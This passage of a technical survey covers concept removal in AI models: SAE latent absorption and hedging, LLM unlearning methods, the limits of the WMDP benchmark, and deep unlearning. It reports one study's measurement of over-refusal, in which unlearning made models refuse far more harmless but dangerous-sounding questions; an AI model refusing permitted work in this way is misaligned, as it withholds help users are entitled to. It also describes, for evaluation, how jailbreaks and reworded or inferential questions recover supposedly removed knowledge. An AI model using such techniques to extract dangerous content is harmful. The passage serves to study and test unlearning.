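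Splitting is less of a problem for removal, because a developer can find the pieces and switch them all off. Chanin and colleagues look for them by adding latents to a classifier one at a time and counting a new piece whenever the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. But having more pieces can make removal harder. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), churches and parachutes involved more latents than nudity or Van Gogh, and those latents were spread more widely. Parachutes were also harder to remove. *SAEmnesia* (2025) avoids splitting by training the SAE with labels, so that each concept gets its own latent. It scored 91.51 percent on average when erasing objects. A developer could presumably label "vehicle" this way, but the labels would have to cover every kind of vehicle.

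Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a category and one of its members. The latent should have represented only the category, but it mixed in the member at about a quarter of the strength.

The reconstruction error explains why. We use the same 20 other animals and 5 dogs, and assume that the encoder and decoder share one direction and have no biases. A pure animal latent reconstructs the other animals perfectly but misses the dog part of each dog, for a total squared error of 5. A latent that points along "animal" plus a quarter of "dog" has a total squared error of about 3.8, because its error is much lower on dogs and only slightly higher on the other animals.

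Switching off this mixed latent would remove all of the animal signal and 29 percent of the dog signal from a dog text. It would also push every other animal slightly away from "dog". With hedging, removing a general concept therefore also affects its specific instances, but imprecisely, and it leaves most of what distinguishes them. Shrinking an SAE to avoid absorption makes hedging worse.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "absorption" for another outcome, in which a family's members lose their own latents and share one. If k members are active at once and α is the size of what distinguishes each of them, sharing gives a lower training loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Switching off the shared latent would affect every member, but the parts that distinguish them would be in the reconstruction error, so they would return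 when the developer added that error back.

### SAEs built for hierarchies

Matryoshka SAEs use several reconstruction losses at once. In the version tested in *Feature Hedging*, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to all 32,768. The smallest group has little room for a dog latent. Without one, its squared error on a dog text would be 2 if its animal latent were inactive, because it would miss both the animal and dog directions, but only 1 if the animal latent were active. Training therefore favors keeping the animal latent active on dogs.

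In the toy experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the standard SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka SAE did not. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs beat the others by 30 to 40 percent on several measures, including absorption. But a Matryoshka SAE's inner groups are in effect very small SAEs, so they show hedging.

*Feature Hedging* balances the two faults by giving the inner groups less weight. Each group's weight is about 0.75 times that of the next larger group, so the first 128 latents count about a third as much as the full set. An SAE trained this way did better on several SAEBench measures than either a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, but both faults remained. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also found absorption in current hierarchical SAEs. The absorption was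 sometimes partial, with a strongly active member latent weakening the category latent without turning it off. The hierarchies these SAEs learned made sense but were mostly shallow.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the taxonomy into the SAE. A latent can have a parent, and it is then active only if its parent is. In tests with 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small, an older language model, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and did better than TopK SAEs.

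This design could in principle turn off a whole branch at once, since setting a parent to zero before the rule applies would silence all its descendants. Cao and colleagues didn't test this. The approach would work only as well as the tree matches the category, and they report that some parent-child pairs still don't belong together and that many latents are never active.

A developer can't reliably find a category's members by looking for latents that are active only when the category's latent is. In one SAE, this test assigned three child latents to a latent for times such as "today" and "morning". Two were about time, but the third responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". Switching off all three would damage the model's handling of politics. The test also misses fully absorbed members, because their latents are active exactly when the category's latent is inactive.

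### A fault of the SAE, not the model

Absorption doesn't show that the model stores a dog's "animal" signal anywhere unusual. In the toy data, the two features were separate by design, but the SAE merged them. In Gemma, the linear probe could still detect the letter S in the activation for "short", using the same direction that worked for other S-words. Projecting out that direction would therefore remove the letter signal that the SAE's main latent missed.

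If a model still writes about bicycles after a developer removes a "vehicle" latent, the developer therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't treat bicycles as vehicles. A probe on the original activations can help separate the possible causes. If the probe finds the vehicle signal in a bicycle text where the latent is inactive, the SAE is at fault. If the latent was fully active, the likelier explanation is that the features specific to bicycles were enough on their own for the model to keep writing about them.

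## Unlearning a whole domain of knowledge in language models

If a developer fine-tunes a language model to unlearn "vehicle" with a forget set that contains no bicycles, the model will lose its knowledge of bicycles only if forgetting spreads beyond the examples in the set. Such gaps are hard to avoid. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may come from training documents nobody has identified, and that a forget set chosen for convenience can leave some of them out.

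### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x, the training minimises the average over the forget set of

log π(y|x)

Developers usually add a second loss term for the retain set, either the ordinary training loss or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. *SoK*, a review of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), points out that gradient ascent treats every token alike. If the forget set contains "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988", the training also makes "The author of" less likely. Training on retain texts with the same sentence structure undoes some of that damage.

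Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the process down. With π_ref as the original model's probability and σ as the logistic function, it minimises the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π_ref))

Differentiating this with respect to log π gives the strength of the push on each text, which is always 1 for gradient ascent and 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) for NPO, where r = π/π_ref. The two are equal at the start of training, when r is 1. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses β = 0.5, so NPO's push falls to 0.18 by the time a text is a hundred times less likely than it was before training. The weakening push protects the rest of the model, but it presumably also limits how far the forgetting reaches beyond the sampled texts.

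Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of output probabilities. Its loss is

E_forget ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, h_ref(x) is the original model's activation, u is a fixed random vector of length 1, c sets the length of the target, and α balances the two terms. The first term pushes activations on forget texts towards a meaningless target, and the second keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values.

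This loss has no term for a text in neither set, so RMU's effect on that text depends on the features it shares with texts in the two sets. Suppose RMU changes a single linear layer by the smallest amount that meets both goals exactly. Every text activates a "general" feature, and a text about a vehicle also activates a "vehicle" feature and a feature for that kind of vehicle, all with strength 1. The forget set covers n kinds of vehicle, the retain set contains only general text, and bicycles appear in neither.

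Suppose the forget set covers n kinds of vehicle. Let a be the share of the move towards cu that the vehicle feature triggers, and b the share that each kind's own feature triggers. Forget texts must move the whole way, so a + b = 1. The smallest change minimises a² + nb², which gives a = n/(n + 1). A text about bicycles, which are not in the forget set, has the vehicle feature but none of the features for the n kinds, so it moves n/(n + 1) of the way. That is half the distance when n = 1 and 90 percent when n = 9.

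If the retain set also includes a text about road traffic that activates the vehicle feature but no particular kind of vehicle, the change can no longer use the vehicle feature. Then a is 0 and the bicycle text is unaffected, however many kinds of vehicle the forget set covers. Real networks are nonlinear and train many weights at once, so these fractions are not predictions. But they suggest that the retain set matters as much as the forget set in determining which unsampled members are removed.

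### WMDP and its missing subtopics

The usual test for unlearning a whole domain is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which appeared in 2024 together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. A good method should bring accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, without lowering the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general and academic knowledge.

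By this measure, recent methods do well. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that steers activations away from the forget texts while the model runs. With Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9 to 58.1 percent.

Some of that forgetting must have extended beyond the forget texts. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any word of seven or more letters from each correct answer appears in WMDP's forget corpus. This was true of 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences. If the other 53.9 percent of cybersecurity questions had kept their original accuracy and the matched ones had fallen to chance, the overall cybersecurity score would have been about 35 percent, well above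 the actual score. This calculation assumes that both groups started at the same accuracy, and the word check also misses answers that are just a number or a short command.

Forgetting doesn't always generalise so well. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that methods could reach a low loss on the forget and retain texts but still fail to generalise to WMDP's questions, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. The suggested reason is that the two sets of texts differ in many ways besides their subject, so a model can learn to tell them apart without using the subject.

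The boundary of the category is also unclear. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. The paper's method lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 58 to 37 percent. A model that guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and answered all 20 harmless ones correctly would also score 37 percent. A score of 25 percent on the full set, which is chance level, would mean the model had lost the harmless material too.

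No published result appears to break down WMDP accuracy by topic within a domain, which would be needed to test whether each topic was removed. Suppose cybersecurity consisted of ten equally large topics, and a method reduced accuracy on nine of them to chance but left the tenth at its original 43.1 percent. The average would be 26.8 percent, almost the same as the best result above. The benchmark's creators warned that relying on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety", as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*.

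### Common facts are harder to remove

Even within the forget set, some members are harder to unlearn than others. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether the frequency of a fact in the training data affects how well a model unlearns it. They wrote 10,000 biographies of invented people and used them to train four small GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20 to 210 million parameters. One sixth of the people, the high-count group, had ten times as many biographies as the others. The models also saw questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them to answer questions about the rest. By the end of training, they answered about 80 percent of the questions about the rest correctly in every group, so by that measure they knew the frequent and less frequent facts about equally well.

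The researchers then made models unlearn questions about either the high-count group or an equally large low-count group. In the smallest model, gradient ascent on questions about employers brought accuracy below 20 percent for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to continue, the model still supplied the employer about 20 percentage points more often for high-count people than for low-count people. Training the model to say "I don't know" left this ability almost unchanged, at 98 percent or more for both groups.

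Larger models lost the answers to questions more readily but kept more of the biographies. This trend is worrying because most unlearning experiments use models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, as *SoK* notes, and companies deploy much larger ones.

A second experiment used real facts and OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. Krishnan and colleagues collected questions about capital cities, book authors and assorted facts from Wikipedia, and counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data. The median frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as the median rare one. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. When it stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact, it usually still recognised that answer as true when asked to judge it, and its score on this test stayed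 at 99 percent or more of its original level.

If this carries over to categories, a model that unlearns "vehicle" should forget unicycles before cars. That order might be better for dangerous knowledge, since widely published facts are easy to find elsewhere. But the study's forget set contained every fact targeted for removal, so the results show unequal forgetting among members in the set and leave open what happens to members outside it.

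### The same fact in other words

A fact can seem to be gone because the test uses the same wording as the training. In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors still assigned up to 17.5 percent probability to reworded versions of the answers, and often more when the question was also reworded.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test called SUITE, which covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. Each topic has 25 facts and three types of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question replaces the topic's name with other clues, such as "the disaster of January 1986". Each question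 has 15 versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

The table shows the percentage of facts about the Challenger disaster that a small Llama model still revealed. The first four columns are for models trained on an earlier dataset, and the last is for models trained on SUITE's own data, which includes direct and reverse questions but no indirect ones. (JensUn++ is the paper's own method, which trains the model to refuse.)

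| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type | Any type, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who asked only direct questions would conclude that RMU had removed 96 percent of the facts, when all of them were still available in some form. NPO did almost as badly until the training data included reverse questions. Indirect questions then also recovered fewer facts, even though the training still didn't include any questions of that type. The share of facts recovered by direct and indirect questions together fell from 28 to 12 percent. Forgetting can therefore generalise to new types of question if the training examples are varied enough. Adding reverse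 questions didn't help RMU.

Some of the same models also forgot too much. On questions about the Space Shuttle Challenger unrelated to the disaster, the original model scored 44 percent, and the models trained on the earlier dataset scored between 0 and 16 percent. The edits had removed related facts while leaving the targeted facts accessible in other ways. A model can also answer an indirect question by deducing the missing fact from others it still has, which is a separate problem from a failure to generalise.

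### When forgetting spreads to related harms

*SoK* reports evidence in the other direction, that a model trained to forget theft also forgets bomb-making. The source is *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, where Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) call this the ripple effect. But theft and bomb-making are only an illustration, and no experiment in that paper unlearned theft alone and then tested for bomb-making.

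The researchers randomly picked 100 of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, for training. They used several methods to teach two models to give low probability to harmful answers to these requests, and mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. Then they tested the models on both halves of the requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows how often ten hand-written jailbreaks produced a harmful answer. "Safe Unlearning" is a version of NPO that also trains the model to refuse.

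| Model | Training | Requests in the forget set | Held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals only | 23.2% | 27.3% |
| Mistral 7B | RMU | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Safe Unlearning | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals only | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe Unlearning | 0.1% | 0.8% |

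Unlearning suppressed harmful answers to held-out requests almost as well as answers to requests in the forget set. Refusal training alone had a much smaller effect, so a general habit of refusing can't fully explain the result. After unlearning, the models also gave far lower probability to harmful answers they had never seen.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlearning some harmful answers affects others. First, activations for harmful answers form a cluster separate from those for harmless ones, so pushing some of them away affects the rest. Second, harmful answers share steps and phrases. For example, a training request about buying a gun illegally and a held-out request about getting a bomb past airport security both led to advice about false identity documents. Unlearning suppressed even the opening "Here's a plan" after a harmful request.

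Because the split was random, the held-out half probably contains many close relatives of the training requests. This makes the result weaker evidence that removing a concept also removes its specific instances. The test shows that forgetting spreads among similar kinds of harmful requests, but not that it would spread to a kind missing from the forget set.

There are signs that removing a general concept might not remove its specific instances. The researchers also tested Llama on 16 categories of risk from a different benchmark, with 15 questions in each and a stronger, automated attack. Many of the failures were in discrimination, harm to children and hate speech, where the harm often comes from the framing rather than any particular piece of knowledge. Requests for persuasive disinformation also got through more often, because it can be written in far more ways than a set of instructions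 for one device.

The spread also made the models refuse more harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. After Safe Unlearning, Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 4.0 to 29.6 percent, while Mistral's rose only from 2.8 to 7.2 percent. Both models still gave useful answers to at least 97 of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works.

### A cue in the prompt

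Such spread may occur because the model has learned to recognise a type of prompt and respond to it differently. Thaker and colleagues found that joining a question from the forget set to one from the retain set could make an unlearned model fail at both. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, examined the internal workings of models to find out why.

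The researchers divided questions about invented authors into three groups: facts to forget, facts to keep, and facts the model had never seen. Before unlearning, the model's activations looked similar for all three groups. After gradient ascent or NPO, the activations for the facts to forget had moved far from those for the other two groups. If unlearning had removed these facts, their activations should have resembled those for facts the model had never seen. The separation means the model could still distinguish the two. Unlearning worked better where the separation was clearer, although this comparison covers only two models and two methods.

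The researchers then asked the model, in one prompt, where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote one of the invented books. The activations moved into the "forget" region, and the model became worse at the ordinary question. Peleg and colleagues found that a single word could have a similar effect. They unlearned the Challenger disaster using the earlier dataset, where "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. Afterward, the models produced by every method except JensUn++ failed when asked which letter in the word repeats first.

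If models learn to react to a cue, an unsampled member disappears only when prompts about it provide the same cue. This would explain the results on reverse questions, which don't name the topic that the model learned to react to. It would also explain the ripple effect if the cue there was something as broad as "this answer is harmful".

The cue spread further in one experiment than in the other. In the study of invented authors, the model treated never-seen authors like the retained ones, so the cue was specific to the authors in the forget set. In the jailbreak study, the cue covered harmful requests in general. The most likely reason is the retain set. The first study's retain set consisted of other invented authors, so only a narrow cue would fit the training data. The second used ordinary conversations, which allowed a broad cue to develop. This matches the linear example, where one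 retain text with the vehicle feature was enough to keep the bicycle from being forgotten. No study seems to have tested this by changing only the retain set and measuring unsampled members.

Related members of a domain can also be connected without a cue in the training data. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) made models forget one language at a time by adjusting neurons. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi had little effect on the other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic made the model noticeably worse at one or more others. The paper suggests that these languages share neurons.

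### Losing the benign uses of a concept

A cue that is too broad can take away uses of a concept that the developer wants to keep. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, measure this with 2,583 pairs of examples across 68 concepts, such as encryption, fraud and surveillance. One example in each pair puts the concept to harmful use and the other to benign use. The researchers first fine-tuned models on both halves, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. A language model scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. (SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own adjusted outputs.)

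| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign examples only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harm but also most of the usefulness, even though its training included the benign examples as a retain set. The other methods left more of both the harm and the usefulness. None came close to separating the harmful and benign uses as well as a model that had never seen the harmful examples, so better separation is possible.

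How well the methods worked on each concept also depended on the model. In Llama, all four methods separated harmful and benign uses of encryption well but did badly on automation. In a small Qwen model, automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the worst for all four. A developer therefore can't assume that harmful and benign uses of a concept will separate well in one model because they did in another.

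These numbers should be treated with some caution. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a model could tell them apart by style. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism. And the paper is inconsistent about how many runs each result is based on, giving three random seeds in one place and a single run in another.

### Holding some members out

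To test this directly, a developer would take a category with a known list of members, build the forget set from some of them, keep the others out of both the forget and retain sets, and measure each held-out member separately. If the category were vehicles, for example, comparing bicycles with traffic lights would show whether forgetting follows the category or spreads to related concepts in general. No published study of language models appears to have done this.

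The random split in the jailbreak study and the overall WMDP scores both fall short of this. *SoK* describes a finding that training on a random 5 percent of a forget set can work about as well as training on the whole set. This is encouraging because the model was not trained directly on the other 95 percent. But a random 5 percent of a large set still includes examples from most of its common topics, so removing whole topics from the sample would be more informative.

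ConceptGuard's data might support such a test. Its annotators merged rare, narrow concepts into broader ones, such as SQL injection into database exploitation. A researcher could make a model unlearn database exploitation without using the SQL injection examples, then test the model on those examples. The published scores cover only the merged concepts.

### Removal during training

Developers who control the original training can filter out texts about the category before training begins. But the model still learns in full from any text the filter misses, such as one that mentions a "bicycle" without using the word "vehicle".

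Gradient routing is designed to work even if some relevant texts were not labelled. During training, texts labelled "forget" can update only a designated part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards. Unlabelled texts can update the whole network. The hope is that the model will use the designated part when it processes an unlabelled text about the same subject, because it has already stored similar material there, and that it will store most of what it learns from that text there too.

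*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested unlearning on a model trained on short stories. The forget set was every story containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland" or their plurals, which came to 20 percent of the data. The experiment varied how many of these stories were labelled and compared gradient routing with filtering and RMU. Gradient routing did especially well when many labels were missing. Another method, which trains a separate module on the labelled stories and then deletes it, made things worse unless all the labels were present.

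*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops the idea into selective gradient masking and uses it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. In a separate test on an artificial two-language dataset, some texts that the model was meant to forget were not labelled as such, but very little information from them leaked into the parts of the network that remained after deletion. The method also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but it makes training less efficient.

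These are the most promising results for a developer who can't list every member of a concept, but they cover missing labels rather than missing members. In the story experiment, an unlabelled story meant to be forgotten still contains one of the three keywords, so it closely resembles the labelled ones. A story about an oak that never uses the word "tree" counts as material to keep. To find out whether removing knowledge of trees also removes knowledge of oaks, someone would have to label stories about some kinds of tree, leave the others unlabelled, and check what the model still knows about each kind.

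## Restoring removed knowledge from related facts that remain

A model that has really lost a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts, whether general or specific. For example, if a model loses "a bicycle can carry a person" but retains the facts that a bicycle is a vehicle and that vehicles carry people, the lost fact follows from those two. If it loses "vehicles carry people" but retains the fact that cars, buses and bicycles do, it can guess the general statement from these instances.

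A whole concept can also be restored from related facts that remain. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer who removes "tiger" has to leave "big" and "striped" in place, because the model needs them for zebras. If a user then defines a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again.

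There is some evidence that language models carry properties from one member of a category to another. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree. The training text indicated this structure only through the properties that entities shared. They mixed the text into the continued training of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. After a model learned a new property of one entity, it was more likely to attribute that property to the entity's closest relative than to attribute to that relative properties learned for entities in other categories. Without the shared properties, this difference disappeared. A model that loses a property of one category member might therefore partly recover it from a close relative. But the experiment tested learning rather than removal, and with the same amount of data the effect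 was weaker in larger models.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn the problem into a definition. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and call the set of facts the model knows K. A set of rules R gives the deductions that anyone could make from those facts. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as necessary. If an unlearning method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

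k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In one example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also contains two related facts, that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. One rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) Removing only the target fails because the other two facts imply it. The developer must also remove either the husband fact or the father fact, but not both.

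A set of facts is a minimal deep unlearning set if removing all of it stops the target from being deduced from the remaining facts, but removing only part of it does not. This example has two such sets, the target with the husband fact and the target with the father fact. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for the minimal set with the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the set used for recall that remain in the model. Suppose the model contains ten facts, the three above and seven unrelated ones.

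| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| Target and father | 100% | 100% | No |
| Target, father and husband | 100% | 87.5% | No |

Real families have more connections. If the model also retains the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the developer must remove that fact too, because the target can be deduced from it alone. Removing one target in the study's dataset can require removing more than ten other facts.

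The EDU-RELAT dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on it and then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. They compared gradient ascent and NPO with two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the target fact. Task vector subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model, and Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of words that became more likely in the overtrained copy.

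The first four columns of figures show accuracy once recall reached at least 80 percent. The last two show recall while accuracy was still at least 80 percent.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Recall, Llama 2 | Recall, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% | 75% | 73% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% | 70% | 44% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% | 58% | 48% |

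Who's Harry Potter did far worse, with accuracy between 7 and 21 percent. No method reached 80 percent on both measures, even though each run had only one target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy, so the hard part was removing the related facts that could restore it. The damage was also mostly to related knowledge. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for biographical facts but dropped to about 60 percent for family relationships.

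The 80 percent threshold is lenient, because the target stops being deducible only when recall reaches 100 percent. But finding every minimal set is computationally hard, so the researchers searched for a sample, and the reported recall may be too low as a result. The printed rules also seem to contain mistakes. Two of the ten rules for "child" would count a child's husband or wife as a child too, and the rule from the example is missing.

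The test also assumes an adversary who asks the model for the remaining facts and combines them, which is reasonable for private or dangerous information. It doesn't measure whether the model makes the deduction itself.

### Facts that make the target likely

Strict rules miss weaker evidence. If an unlearned model can no longer name who runs a company but can still name who signs its executive decisions, the missing answer is easy to guess. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore use a language model as a judge instead of rules. They first ask the unlearned model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as possible answers, and keep the facts that get a "yes" with a high enough confidence score. These facts form a graph of paths up to three steps long from the target fact's subject to its object. The judge, a stronger model called o4-mini, then rates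 from 0 to 5 how well the graph supports the target fact.

The researchers took 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a large encyclopedic database, and tested five unlearning methods on a Llama and a Qwen model. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating after unlearning. In most settings, the score was at least 20 percent lower when the judge was given the related facts as well as the target, and in more than half it was over 30 percent lower. For example, NPO's score on Qwen fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one setting. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little. One method's score on Llama fell by 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, because the method had hardly removed anything to begin with.

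The judge's conclusions are also less certain than deductions. In one case, a model had apparently lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge inferred this fact from two that remained: B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The inference is a good guess, but it doesn't follow from those two facts. However, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 cases.

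### Questions that take several steps

A model can also fail a direct question about a fact but still use the fact to answer a longer question. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, test this with facts from Wikidata, a public database. If the fact to be removed is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, a longer question might ask which physicist who developed relativity won one. The training uses only direct questions, so the longer ones test whether the forgetting generalises.

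The benchmark scores forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions but 0.41 on multi-step questions and 0.21 on reversed ones. The paper's own method, NEDS, scored 1.00 on direct and multi-step questions and 0.73 on reversed ones. After NEDS, the model scored 0.70 on unrelated facts, close to the original model's 0.73.

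NEDS trains the model to keep facts closely related to the target, whereas deep unlearning may require removing some of them. A model could therefore do well on GONE because it no longer infers the removed fact, while still providing all the related facts a person needs to infer it.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include questions that combine a general rule with a specific case, which is closer to the relation between a category and its members. They tested six unlearning methods on three models. In 12 of the 18 combinations, unlearning reduced accuracy on these questions by a smaller share than on direct questions. In the worst case, accuracy on direct questions fell by 6 percent while accuracy on rule-and-case questions rose by 55 percent. In the other six combinations, unlearning reduced accuracy on rule-and-case questions by a larger share, so it is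 not always less effective against this kind of reasoning. The benchmark also builds these questions by linking pairs of facts, so the "rule" need not be a statement about a category.

### Cutting the supporting paths

If the remaining facts restore the target, a developer can remove some of those facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method that automatically chooses which ones to remove. It starts from the target's subject and prompts the model for related people or things, then repeats this for each answer until it reaches the target's object. It also reads possible connections from the model's middle layers, because the model's answers don't include all of them. Another language model discards paths that don't support the target. DUMIC then looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every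 remaining path, and adds those facts to the forget set.

For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father. Removing either fact prevents that inference.

The researchers tested DUMIC on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. The table shows the results with NPO. The forgetting score measures how much the supporting paths were weakened, and the other columns give the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

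| Facts in the forget set | Forgetting, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby facts, Qwen | Forgetting, Gemma4-31B | Nearby facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% |

Gemma's perfect score doesn't show successful unlearning, because the model's score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but left many of Gemma's supporting paths usable. It also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average forgetting score over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more supporting paths. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) instead applies full forgetting pressure to the target and a limited amount to supporting facts.

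A minimum cut could affect more facts than necessary in a taxonomy. A model can infer that a bicycle is a vehicle from two links, that a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle and that a wheeled vehicle is a vehicle. Cutting either link blocks the inference, but cutting the second also affects cars, buses and every other wheeled vehicle. DUMIC weighs a link by the model's confidence in it, not by how many other facts depend on it, so it would cut the second link if the model's confidence in that link were slightly lower than in the first.

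### Editing a category or a member

Knowledge editing replaces a fact instead of removing it, and two studies from 2024 tested whether such changes pass between categories and their members. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) edited categories using ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. They replaced the model's definition of each concept with that of another concept, then asked the model whether the old instances still belonged. For example, if "publisher" is redefined as a very tall building, the model should no longer classify Victoria University Press as a publisher.

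The definitions were much easier to change than the memberships. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, Llama 2 7B reproduced the new definition with over 90 percent accuracy, but at most 36 percent of memberships changed. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100 percent on the definition and changed less than 1 percent of memberships. The model evidently doesn't rely on the definition of "publisher" each time it classifies a company. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports the same pattern for ROME, with the old instances still counted as members after the definition changed.

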